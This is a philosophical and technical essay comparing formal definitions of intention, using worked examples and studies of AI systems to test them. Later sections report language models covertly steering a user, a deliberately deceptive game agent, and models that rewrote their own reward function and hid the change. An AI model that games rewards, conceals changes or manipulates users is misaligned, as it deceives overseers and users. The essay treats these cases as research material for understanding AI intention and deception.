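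If we guarantee the hit, leaving the lever alone is worth 4, the same as pulling it, and a tie is enough for the hit to count as intended. If we guarantee only the stop, leaving the lever alone is worth 5, and if we guarantee only the death, it is worth −1. So the agent intends to hit the man and stop the trolley but doesn't intend to kill him, as the 2015 definition also implied.

Now suppose the model has no separate variable for the hit, and the man's death itself stops the trolley. Guaranteeing his death then saves the five and makes leaving the lever alone worth 4, so the agent intends to kill him. Adding a variable for the hit removes this intention, whereas the extra variable in the student example added one.

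Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the model without the hit is appropriate if the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This fits the idea that the model represents the agent's beliefs. But it means that two people who pull the lever for the same reason can differ in whether they intend to kill, because only one of them can imagine the man surviving the hit. We could instead separate two events whenever the agent would agree, if asked, that one could happen without the other. Almost anyone would agree that a person can survive being hit by a trolley.

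Even when the variables are separate, the agent can intend to kill the man if the death itself is useful. Suppose the man is on an ordinary side track and is about to blow up ten other people. Pulling the lever saves fifteen people and kills one, so it is worth 14. Leaving the lever alone would be worth 5 if the five were guaranteed to survive, and 9 if the man were guaranteed to die, because his death saves the ten. With both guarantees it would be worth 14, the same as pulling the lever, so the agent intends to save the five and to kill the man. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner regard this as the right result.

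### What the chosen action is compared with

Most of the agents so far have had one alternative. When an agent has several, we have to decide which of them belong in the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example in which the obvious choice, including all of them, fails.

Daniel is a philanthropist who values each school and each clinic he supports at 1. His first programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and his second supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each programme has an overhead of 1. After overhead, the first is worth 8 and the second is worth 6, so he chooses the first over the second and over doing nothing.

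| What we fix as the first programme would leave it | Second programme | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 |
| Schools | 9 | 5 |
| Clinics | 5 | 4 |
| Schools and clinics | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, fixing the schools is enough, because the second programme is then worth 9. Fixing the clinics isn't enough, so Daniel intends to support schools but not clinics. This is hard to accept, because he cares equally about both and pays for four clinics. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, schools and clinics pass only together, so he intends both.

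The 2015 definition, which has no reference set, also gives the wrong answer. If neither programme can support any schools, the first is worth 3 and the second 4, so Daniel switches. If neither can support any clinics, the first is worth 4 and the second 1, so he doesn't. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe intentions as "counterfactual contrasts over influence diagrams", but they contrast what the agent would do with and without some part of the diagram, which doesn't let us compare the chosen action with one particular alternative.

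Comparing every action with doing nothing would solve Daniel's case, but it fails in another. Someone can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or save nobody. Each life saved has a utility of 10 for him and any rescue has a disutility of 1, but saving Tom and Jim would also ruin his new shoes, at a disutility of 10.5. The net utility is 9 for saving George and 8.5 for saving Tom and Jim, so he saves George and keeps his shoes clean.

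When the alternative is doing nothing, he acts only to save George, since guaranteeing George's life makes doing nothing worth 10, while guaranteeing clean shoes leaves it at 0. To find out whether he also intends to spare his shoes, we have to compare saving George with saving Tom and Jim. Saving the two is worth 19 if we guarantee clean shoes and 18.5 if we guarantee George's life. He therefore intends both to save George and to spare his shoes.

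In a third example, a man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, take a job that pays the same and pleases his parents, or not work. He values the money at 5, impressing his girlfriend at 3 and pleasing his parents at 2, and working has a disutility of 1. He takes the first job, which is worth 7. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because not working would be worth only 5 or 3 if one of these were guaranteed, but 8 if both were. Compared with the other job, which is worth 6, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, since he would earn the money either way.

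Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest choosing the reference set to suit the viewpoint. It might contain the default action, which is often to do nothing, and the action that society considers morally right. They add that a smaller set reduces computation, and that the default can't be the only member if it is what the agent actually did. They accept that people may disagree about which set is right.

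This flexibility is useful, but it is odd for a definition of intention to use a moral standard to choose the alternatives. The man with the new shoes avoided ruining them whether or not anyone thinks he should have saved Tom and Jim. Rescuing them belongs in the comparison because he could have done it and knew that he could.

### One alternative at a time

These results may not require restricting the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the chosen action with the best alternative, while Ward and colleagues require only that at least one alternative become at least as good. The two requirements are equivalent for passing the guarantee test, because the best alternative reaches a given level exactly when at least one alternative does. Any difference between them is in minimality.

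In the 2018 definition, every smaller set must fail against every alternative. Ward and colleagues' third condition requires smaller sets to fail the same inequality, but doesn't specify whether they must fail it against all alternatives or only against the one that satisfied it. Their appendix restates the 2018 notion of intending to influence a variable relative to a single alternative policy, which suggests judging minimality against that same alternative.

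With this reading, Daniel's case comes out right even if we allow every alternative. Compared with the second programme, the schools are a minimal set. Compared with doing nothing, schools and clinics together are a minimal set, and it no longer matters that the schools alone would have been enough against the second programme. The other examples work too:

| | Smaller sets must fail against every alternative | Smaller sets must fail against the same alternative |
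|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Schools | Schools and clinics |
| The man who saves George | George's life and clean shoes | George's life and clean shoes |
| The man who takes the first job | Impressing his girlfriend | The money and impressing his girlfriend |

This reading lets irrelevant alternatives create intentions. Suppose someone buys milk, which is worth 5 to her. She could have stayed at home, which is worth 0, or jumped off a cliff, which is worth −1000 because it would kill her. If we compare buying milk with jumping, guaranteeing her survival raises the value of jumping to 0, guaranteeing the milk raises it to −995, and guaranteeing both raises it to 5, which equals the value of buying milk. Survival therefore belongs to a minimal set, so on this reading she bought the milk partly in order to stay alive. The same will be true of almost everything people do, as long as we count jumping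 off a cliff as an alternative.

The stricter rule avoids this. Guaranteeing the milk alone makes staying at home worth 5, so the pair of milk and survival is not minimal. But for the same reason, the rule does not count Daniel's clinics as intended, because a smaller set passes the test against a different alternative.

It seems better to include only alternatives the agent seriously considered. The woman may have thought about staying in, but she probably never thought about the cliff. If she were a cliff diver who had decided the water was too shallow and gone shopping instead, it would be reasonable to say she did so partly to stay alive. We can't exclude the cliff just because it is worse than staying at home. Doing nothing is also worse for Daniel than the second programme, and we need the comparison with doing nothing to find that he intends to support clinics.

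### Equally good alternatives

Judging each alternative separately also helps with ties. Suppose Louis has a second bomb that would have exactly the same effects as the first. If the reference set includes using it, that alternative is worth 90 even with nothing guaranteed. The empty set then passes, as it does with Bob's matches and lighter, so under the 2018 definition Louis doesn't intend to kill anyone.

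The result depends on an exact tie. If the second bomb were slightly heavier, so that using it was worth 89, the empty set would fail. Guaranteeing both deaths would make not planting worth 100, and Louis would again intend both deaths. Whether he is a murderer shouldn't depend on the weight of a bomb he didn't use.

If we compare his act with each alternative separately, he intends both deaths relative to planting no bomb, and intends nothing relative to using the other bomb. Both answers are right, because he planted a bomb to kill two people and had no reason to choose that bomb over the other.

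Ward and colleagues need this reading to support their conclusion that the recommendation algorithm intentionally causes users to watch when it shows addictive content. Showing each user the genre they prefer, comedy or drama, works just as well, so if that policy is in the reference set and smaller sets have to fail against every alternative, the algorithm intends nothing. If we instead compare addictive content with always showing comedy, the alternative succeeds only with the half of users who prefer comedy. Guaranteeing that the others watch too makes it just as good as addictive content, so the algorithm intentionally causes users who prefer drama to watch. A comparison with always showing drama gives the same result for users who prefer comedy.

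### Intending one thing rather than another

Peet argues on independent grounds that intention relates an agent, an action and an alternative, much as a preference is always for one thing over another. When someone says only that she intends to do something, we normally take her to mean she intends to do it rather than not do it.

Peet's main example is a variant of the poisoned-water case, in which Ben is paid to pump poisonous gas into a house and carries on after discovering a family inside. It sounds false to say that Ben intends to kill the family, or that he intends to kill them rather than let them live. It sounds much better to say that he intends to kill them rather than stop pumping. Peet's explanation is that Ben is only partially committed to the killing. If the family could escape while he kept pumping, he would let them, without having to change his mind about anything.

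This also resolves the cases of incompatible results. Millie intends to kill Mr Smith rather than neither of the Smiths, and to kill Ms Smith rather than neither, but doesn't intend to kill either one rather than the other. The man with two video games likewise intends to hit each target rather than neither. His two intentions are consistent even though he can't hit both targets.

One objection is that we never rank an action above every possible alternative, since we haven't thought of most of them. Peet suggests that the comparison may cover only realistic or relevant alternatives, or that people may divide the possibilities coarsely until a new one comes to mind. Under either answer, the alternatives compared with an ordinary trip to the shop would not include the cliff.

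However, Peet's relation differs from the one in the formal definitions. Suppose Ben values the payment at 100 and the family's deaths at −50, so pumping is worth 50 and stopping is worth 0. If the payment were guaranteed, stopping would be worth 100 and he would stop. If the deaths were guaranteed, stopping would be worth −50 and he would still pump. So under the formal definitions, he intends the payment and not the deaths, even relative to stopping. For Peet, he intends to kill the family relative to stopping because he chose a course that includes their deaths over one that doesn't, whereas the formal definitions identify what made that course worth choosing.

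So we can't use how people talk about intending one thing "rather than" another as direct evidence for a formal definition. But formal definitions can adopt the idea of naming the alternative as part of the answer. The man with two job offers took the first job rather than no job both for the money and to impress his girlfriend, but he took it rather than the second job only to impress her. These answers conflict only if we leave out the alternatives.

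## What people's judgements and tests on AI systems show

So far, the arguments for and against each definition have relied mostly on intuitions about invented examples. Other evidence comes from asking larger groups of people about someone's intentions, and from applying a definition to a working AI system. Neither kind of evidence yet favours one definition over the others, mainly because the studies use cases on which the definitions agree.

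### Trolley stories

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their 2015 model on 100 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants read stories in which a man called Hank throws a switch and sends a runaway trolley from the main line to a side track. The stories differed only in who was on each track, which could be one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother. At least one track always held a single person, which left 11 combinations.

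Participants said whether throwing the switch was morally permissible, whether Hank threw it "in order to kill" whoever was on the side track, and whether he threw it in order not to kill whoever was on the main line. They also rated on a slider whether Hank valued all lives equally or only his loved ones. In every combination, they were more likely to say that he acted to save people than that he acted to kill, although throwing the switch did both. They were most likely to say he acted to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he killed his brother.

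The model is not given Hank's utilities when it predicts these answers. It generates many possible Hanks with different utilities, keeps those who would have thrown the switch, and computes what each intended. The proportion who intended to kill is the predicted answer. To predict whether people find the act permissible, the model gives the inferred intention a weight of 0.8 and the net number of lives saved a weight of 0.2. Its predictions correlated with the average answers at *R* = 0.97, or 0.95 in a version with fewer parameters.

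This is a close fit, but the counterfactual test contributes little to it. Suppose Hank hates his brother, so that his brother's death is worth 2 to him, while saving a stranger on the main line is worth 1 and throwing the switch has a disutility of 0.05. Throwing it is worth 2.95. Doing nothing is worth 2 if the death is guaranteed, 1 if the rescue is guaranteed, and 3 if both are. Doing nothing is better than throwing the switch only when both are guaranteed, so he intends both. If he would rather his brother lived, he doesn't intend the death. Because throwing a switch is so easy, under this test Hank intends practically any result he welcomes. A much cruder rule, that people intend whatever results they like, would have predicted the same answers.

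The stories also can't distinguish between the published definitions. Hank is certain what will happen, he has one alternative, and the values of the two results are simply added together. Under these conditions, definitions based on guaranteeing sets of results give the same verdicts as those based on preventing them, and with only one setting, Definition 6 gives the same verdicts as the 2018 definition.

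The one exception concerns tests that consider a single result at a time. If we prevent only the brother's death, throwing the switch is still worth 0.95 to the Hank who hates him, so a one-at-a-time test implies that he doesn't intend to kill his brother. Participants were more willing to say that Hank meant to kill when the victim was his brother, which is some evidence against such tests. The evidence is weak, because participants may have imagined a Hank who didn't care about the stranger at all, and in that case the brother's death passes the test by itself.

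Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on earlier findings that people judge throwing the switch less permissible on the loop track than on the ordinary side track. These findings fit the view that the agent intends to hit the man on the loop, but all the definitions imply this, so the findings don't distinguish between them.

Participants in 2015 weren't asked about the side-side track, although their judgements could help show which alternatives belong in the reference set. With the numbers used earlier, throwing both switches is worth −0.10. If the five were guaranteed to survive, throwing only the first would be worth −0.05, so under the 2018 definition the agent intends to save them if the reference set includes that option. But if the set contains only doing nothing, guaranteeing their survival changes nothing, since they are safe unless someone throws the first switch. The agent then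 intends only to save the person on the main line. If people say that the agent threw the second switch to save the five, as seems likely, that would be a reason to include half-finished plans among the alternatives.

Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 thesis adds two studies with participants, one on extended plans under uncertainty and one on people who do the right thing for the wrong reasons. The definitions disagree most in cases of uncertainty, but choosing between them would require asking participants separately about each result the agent might have intended.

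### Moving the coin

Under Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition, an agent intended an outcome if it would change its policy once that outcome was fixed. They apply this definition to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. Di Langosco and colleagues found in 2022 that agents trained on these levels learn to run to the end and ignore the coin if it is anywhere else. Agents trained with the coin in varying places learn to go for the coin itself.

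When the coin is directly in front of it, an agent with the standard training still runs to the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it never intended to get the coin. An agent with the more varied training no longer heads for the end, so they conclude that it did intend to get it. They note that they can't check every minimal set in practice. The experiment therefore shows only that getting the coin wasn't by itself a sufficient reason for the standard agent to run to the end.

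A true guarantee would credit the agent with the coin whatever it did. Putting the coin in front of the agent falls slightly short of this, because the agent still has to take it. When the coin is away from the agent's usual route, the experiment is closer to a prevention test, since running to the end no longer collects the coin. The standard agent keeps running either way. The experiment is good evidence that the two kinds of training produce different goals, a difference we couldn't have seen on ordinary levels, but it doesn't favour guarantee tests over prevention tests.

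### Adding a sentence to a prompt

Ward and colleagues also try the behavioural definition on GPT-4. In one demonstration, a user writes that he may be having a heart attack and asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin, provided he isn't allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to make the user seek medical help.

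In another demonstration, GPT-4 is instructed to make the user say "banana". When the user asks what to have for breakfast, it hints at a long yellow fruit. It agrees and stops hinting if the user has already suggested a banana, but keeps hinting at a banana if the user has suggested an apple, so it wasn't trying to get the user to say "apple". In another version, the instructions add that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 then steers the user towards "monkey" first and, once the user has said it, towards "banana".

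The banana game is the more convincing test because we know GPT-4's goal from its instructions, and the apple condition shows that it doesn't change its behaviour whenever the user names a fruit. The aspirin case has no such control. These are early demonstrations on a 2023 model, with one example exchange per condition, and researchers would have to repeat them many times on current models before drawing conclusions about those models. They also don't help us choose a definition, because GPT-4 would have no reason to hint at bananas either if the user were certain to say the word or if the user could never say it.

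Their last example shows how the method can go wrong. A user asks GPT-4 to translate a French text that contains instructions for making an explosive, and GPT-4 translates it. When the user names the explosive and adds that he already knows how to make it, GPT-4 refuses. The added sentence was meant to ensure that the user would have this knowledge whatever GPT-4 did. Because GPT-4 changed its behaviour, it had translated the text in order to teach him, on a naive reading of the definition.

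Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, in which case the user's sentence changed its beliefs. Or it may have understood the text all along, but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned the explosive. In that case the sentence changed its goals, and Ward and colleagues allow that GPT-4 may have intended to instruct the user after all. An intervention in a causal model changes neither the agent's beliefs nor its goals.

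GPT-4's refusal is also a reason for doubt. If GPT-4 had translated the text only to inform the user, learning that he was already informed would have made the translation pointless but not objectionable. The behavioural definition counts any change of policy, even one unrelated to losing a reason to act.

Two more prompts could separate these explanations. The first would name the explosive without saying what the user knows. The second would say that the user already knows everything in the text, without naming its subject. If GPT-4 refused the first and translated the second, the name would explain the refusal, and we would have no evidence that GPT-4 intended to teach anyone anything.

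Such controls matter because a single sentence can have a large effect on a language model even when it guarantees nothing. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers stopped a model at 240 points in its reasoning about moves on a grid and added a sentence. In one condition, the sentence said that the model's second-choice move was correct. The main analysis covers the 201 cases where the suggested move differed from the one the model had eventually made. When the eventual move had a probability below 0.7 at that point, the model switched to the suggested move every time. Even when the probability was 0.95 or more, the model switched in 62.5% of cases. The experiment also included a neutral sentence of similar form that named no move, which is the kind of control the aspirin example needs.

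Researchers might also be able to check directly whether an added sentence has changed a model's beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes how to estimate how strongly a model believes something from a range of its choices. The method assumes that a single degree of belief, between 0 and 1, captures all the information about the fact that affects those choices. If this number stayed the same after the sentence was added, a change in beliefs about that fact would be unlikely to explain the change in behaviour.

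### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes a measure that needs neither the agent's utilities nor its reaction to a guarantee. It requires a model of the environment, with the probability of each result of each action, and the agent's policy. From these we can calculate three probabilities for any result: *P*, the chance of reaching it under the agent's policy, and *P*max and *P*min, the highest and lowest chances that any policy in a chosen set could achieve. Then:

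Agency = *P*max − *P*min

Intention quotient = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

Agency measures how much the agent could affect the result. The quotient is 1 if the agent makes the result as likely as it can and 0 if it makes the result as unlikely as it can. A high quotient is evidence that the agent was trying to reach the result, and agency indicates how much to trust that evidence.

For the operation with three possible results, where the patient will certainly die without surgery, the figures are as follows.

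| | Chance with the operation | Highest chance | Lowest chance | Agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Remission | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Death | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 |

The surgeon does all she can to bring about a cure or a remission and to avoid a death. The published counterfactual definitions failed to give this natural answer, which doesn't depend on the disutility of operating or on how we divide chance into settings. The measure also does well on other difficult cases. The student's evening shift gives her the lowest available chance of passing her exam, so the quotient for passing is 0. The woman who takes the pill would have slept well anyway, so her agency over her sleep is 0 and the quotient is undefined.

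However, the quotient depends on options the agent rejected. Suppose the surgeon could also perform a riskier operation, with a 0.20 chance of a cure, a 0.30 chance of a remission and the same disutility of 1. She wouldn't choose it, because it would be worth 3.4 to her and the original operation is worth 4.3. But the highest achievable chance of a cure would be 0.20, so her quotient for the cure would fall from 1 to 0.25, even though she has only preferred a better overall chance of survival to a better chance of a cure.

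Cano Córdoba also draws no conclusion from the experiments unless average agency is at least 0.5. The surgeon's agency over a cure is only 0.05, and the distant assassin, with a 0.01 chance of hitting his target, would also fall far short. The thesis treats low agency as a lack of evidence, not a lack of intention, and suggests looking at how the agent would behave in similar situations where it had more control.

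The experiments apply the method to a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a wet road, with a parked truck blocking the view. Cano Córdoba wrote three driving policies by hand. One drives to the end of the street but hits the pedestrian if possible, another ignores the pedestrian, and the third is cautious. For the policy that hits the pedestrian when possible, the original accident gave a quotient of 0.73 but an agency of only 0.18, too low to support a conclusion. The method then varied the slipperiness of the road, the pedestrian's caution and the visibility, and averaged the results, giving more weight to moments with higher agency.

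| Driving policy | Accidents analysed | Quotient | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The method counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. Its classifications of the first and last policies therefore matched their design, but it reached no conclusion about the one that ignores pedestrians. Cano Córdoba says a proper validation would compare these scores with people's judgements of the agents.

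The measure can't by itself distinguish a goal from a side effect that is certain to accompany it. In the plain garage fire, the payment and the destruction of Alice's car both have an agency of 1 and a quotient of 1. Two results that have the same probability under every policy always have equal quotients, however differently the agent feels about them.

To separate the payment from the destruction of the car, we have to change the situation. Suppose we add a night on which Bob knows that his insurance has lapsed. He doesn't set fire to the garage, although a fire would still destroy the car, so his quotient for the car that night is 0. The car's average over both nights is 0.5, while the payment keeps its quotient of 1 because Bob has no agency over it on the second night. This separates the two results only because the lapsed insurance prevents the payment, so it is in effect a prevention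 test. We could also separate them by guaranteeing the payment, with a night on which the insurer pays regardless.

Leaving out the agent's beliefs can also make a mistake look intentional. Cano Córdoba describes a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80 km/h and therefore appears to speed intentionally in slow areas. He accepts this result because the danger to other road users is the same as if the speeding were intentional. That may be a good reason to hold the manufacturer responsible, but the definitions based on an agent's own model would imply that the car was trying to obey the limit.

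### Intention at the level of design

Starace and colleagues propose four levels of safeguards for research on deceptive AI, modelled on the biosafety levels for work with dangerous organisms. Their framework covers only systems that meet Ward and his co-authors' definition of deception, which requires intention. Starace and colleagues avoid the problem of an AI system's beliefs by assessing intention "at the design level". On their account, an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture.

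The test is easy to apply to their own research, in which they built a deceptive character for a text-based role-playing game. One stage of the program inverts a profile of what the player wants. The next stage uses the false profile to write advice that seems helpful but steers the player away from his real goal. Nobody would build the inverting stage except to mislead players, and if players were sure to be misled anyway, the designers could leave that stage out. They assign this research to the second of their four levels.

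The test is harder to apply to deception that nobody designed. One of Starace and colleagues' eight case studies is an experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on increasingly serious ways of gaming their rewards. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function and hid the change. Starace and colleagues put this research at the highest level, but say the evasion emerged through generalisation and not through explicit optimisation. If so, hiding the change wasn't the reason for the architecture, and the design-level test implies that the hiding wasn't intentional. To count it as deception, we would have to apply a definition of intention to the models themselves.

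The design-level test therefore identifies what the designers intended, which can differ from what the system intends. This is awkward for a framework meant to classify research by its risks, whatever the researchers' motives. The case studies also rely on descriptions of each system and don't fix any outcomes to see whether its behaviour changes, so they don't help us choose between guarantee and prevention tests.

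### An experiment that would separate the definitions

Asking people about cases where the definitions disagree would do more to help choose between them than running more tests on AI systems. Such tests can show whether a system behaves as we would expect if it had a certain goal. But the definitions can disagree about why someone acts even when the behaviour is the same, as they do for the surgeon, who operates in all three versions of her case.

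Her case would be easier to present to people as a game, where the values are explicit. A player can buy a ticket that has a 0.05 chance of winning $10, a 0.60 chance of winning $8 and a 0.35 chance of winning nothing. Participants are told that the player cares only about money and values every dollar equally. Half of them read that the ticket costs $1, and the other half that it costs $5. The ticket is worth buying at either price, with an average profit of $4.30 at $1 and $0.30 at $5. Before the draw, participants say whether she bought the ticket in order to win $10, and whether she bought it in order to win $8. The questions should use "in order to", as in the 2015 study, because "intends" may lead people to think about how likely she is to win.

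A separate story would describe the pill with the sedative. Participants would say whether the woman took it in order to sleep undisturbed that night.

| | Ticket costs $1 | Ticket costs $5 | Took the pill to sleep undisturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 definition | $10 only | $10 only | Yes |
| Definition 6, one setting per result | $8 only | Both prizes | Yes |
| Prevention test on sets of results | $8 only | Both prizes | No |
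| Any improvement on the alternative | Both prizes | Both prizes | No |

The prevention test in the table replaces a prize with winning nothing, and the last row is the repaired rule suggested for the surgeon. Each row has a different pattern of answers. Varying the price is most useful because it leaves the prizes and their probabilities unchanged. If people were more willing to say that the player was after the $10 when the ticket cost $5, that would support Definition 6 or the prevention test, and the pill story could then help distinguish between them.

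The pill story also needs a comparison, since people might mention sleep only because the story does. In another version, the woman must take either the pill or a slightly cheaper stimulant that would keep her awake, and she chooses the pill. Both the guarantee and prevention tests now imply that sleep was one of her reasons. If the prevention test is right, people should mention sleep much more often in this version than in the original. The guarantee definitions predict that people will mention it in both.

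The experiment could also test whether Definition 6 should depend on how we divide chance into settings. Some participants would read that a computer picks one of three results, and others that it picks one of 100 numbered slots, of which 5 pay $10 and 60 pay $8. In the slot version with a $1 ticket, all 5 of the $10 slots and 48 of the $8 slots form a minimal group, so the player now intends both prizes under Definition 6. The other three rows of the table stay the same.
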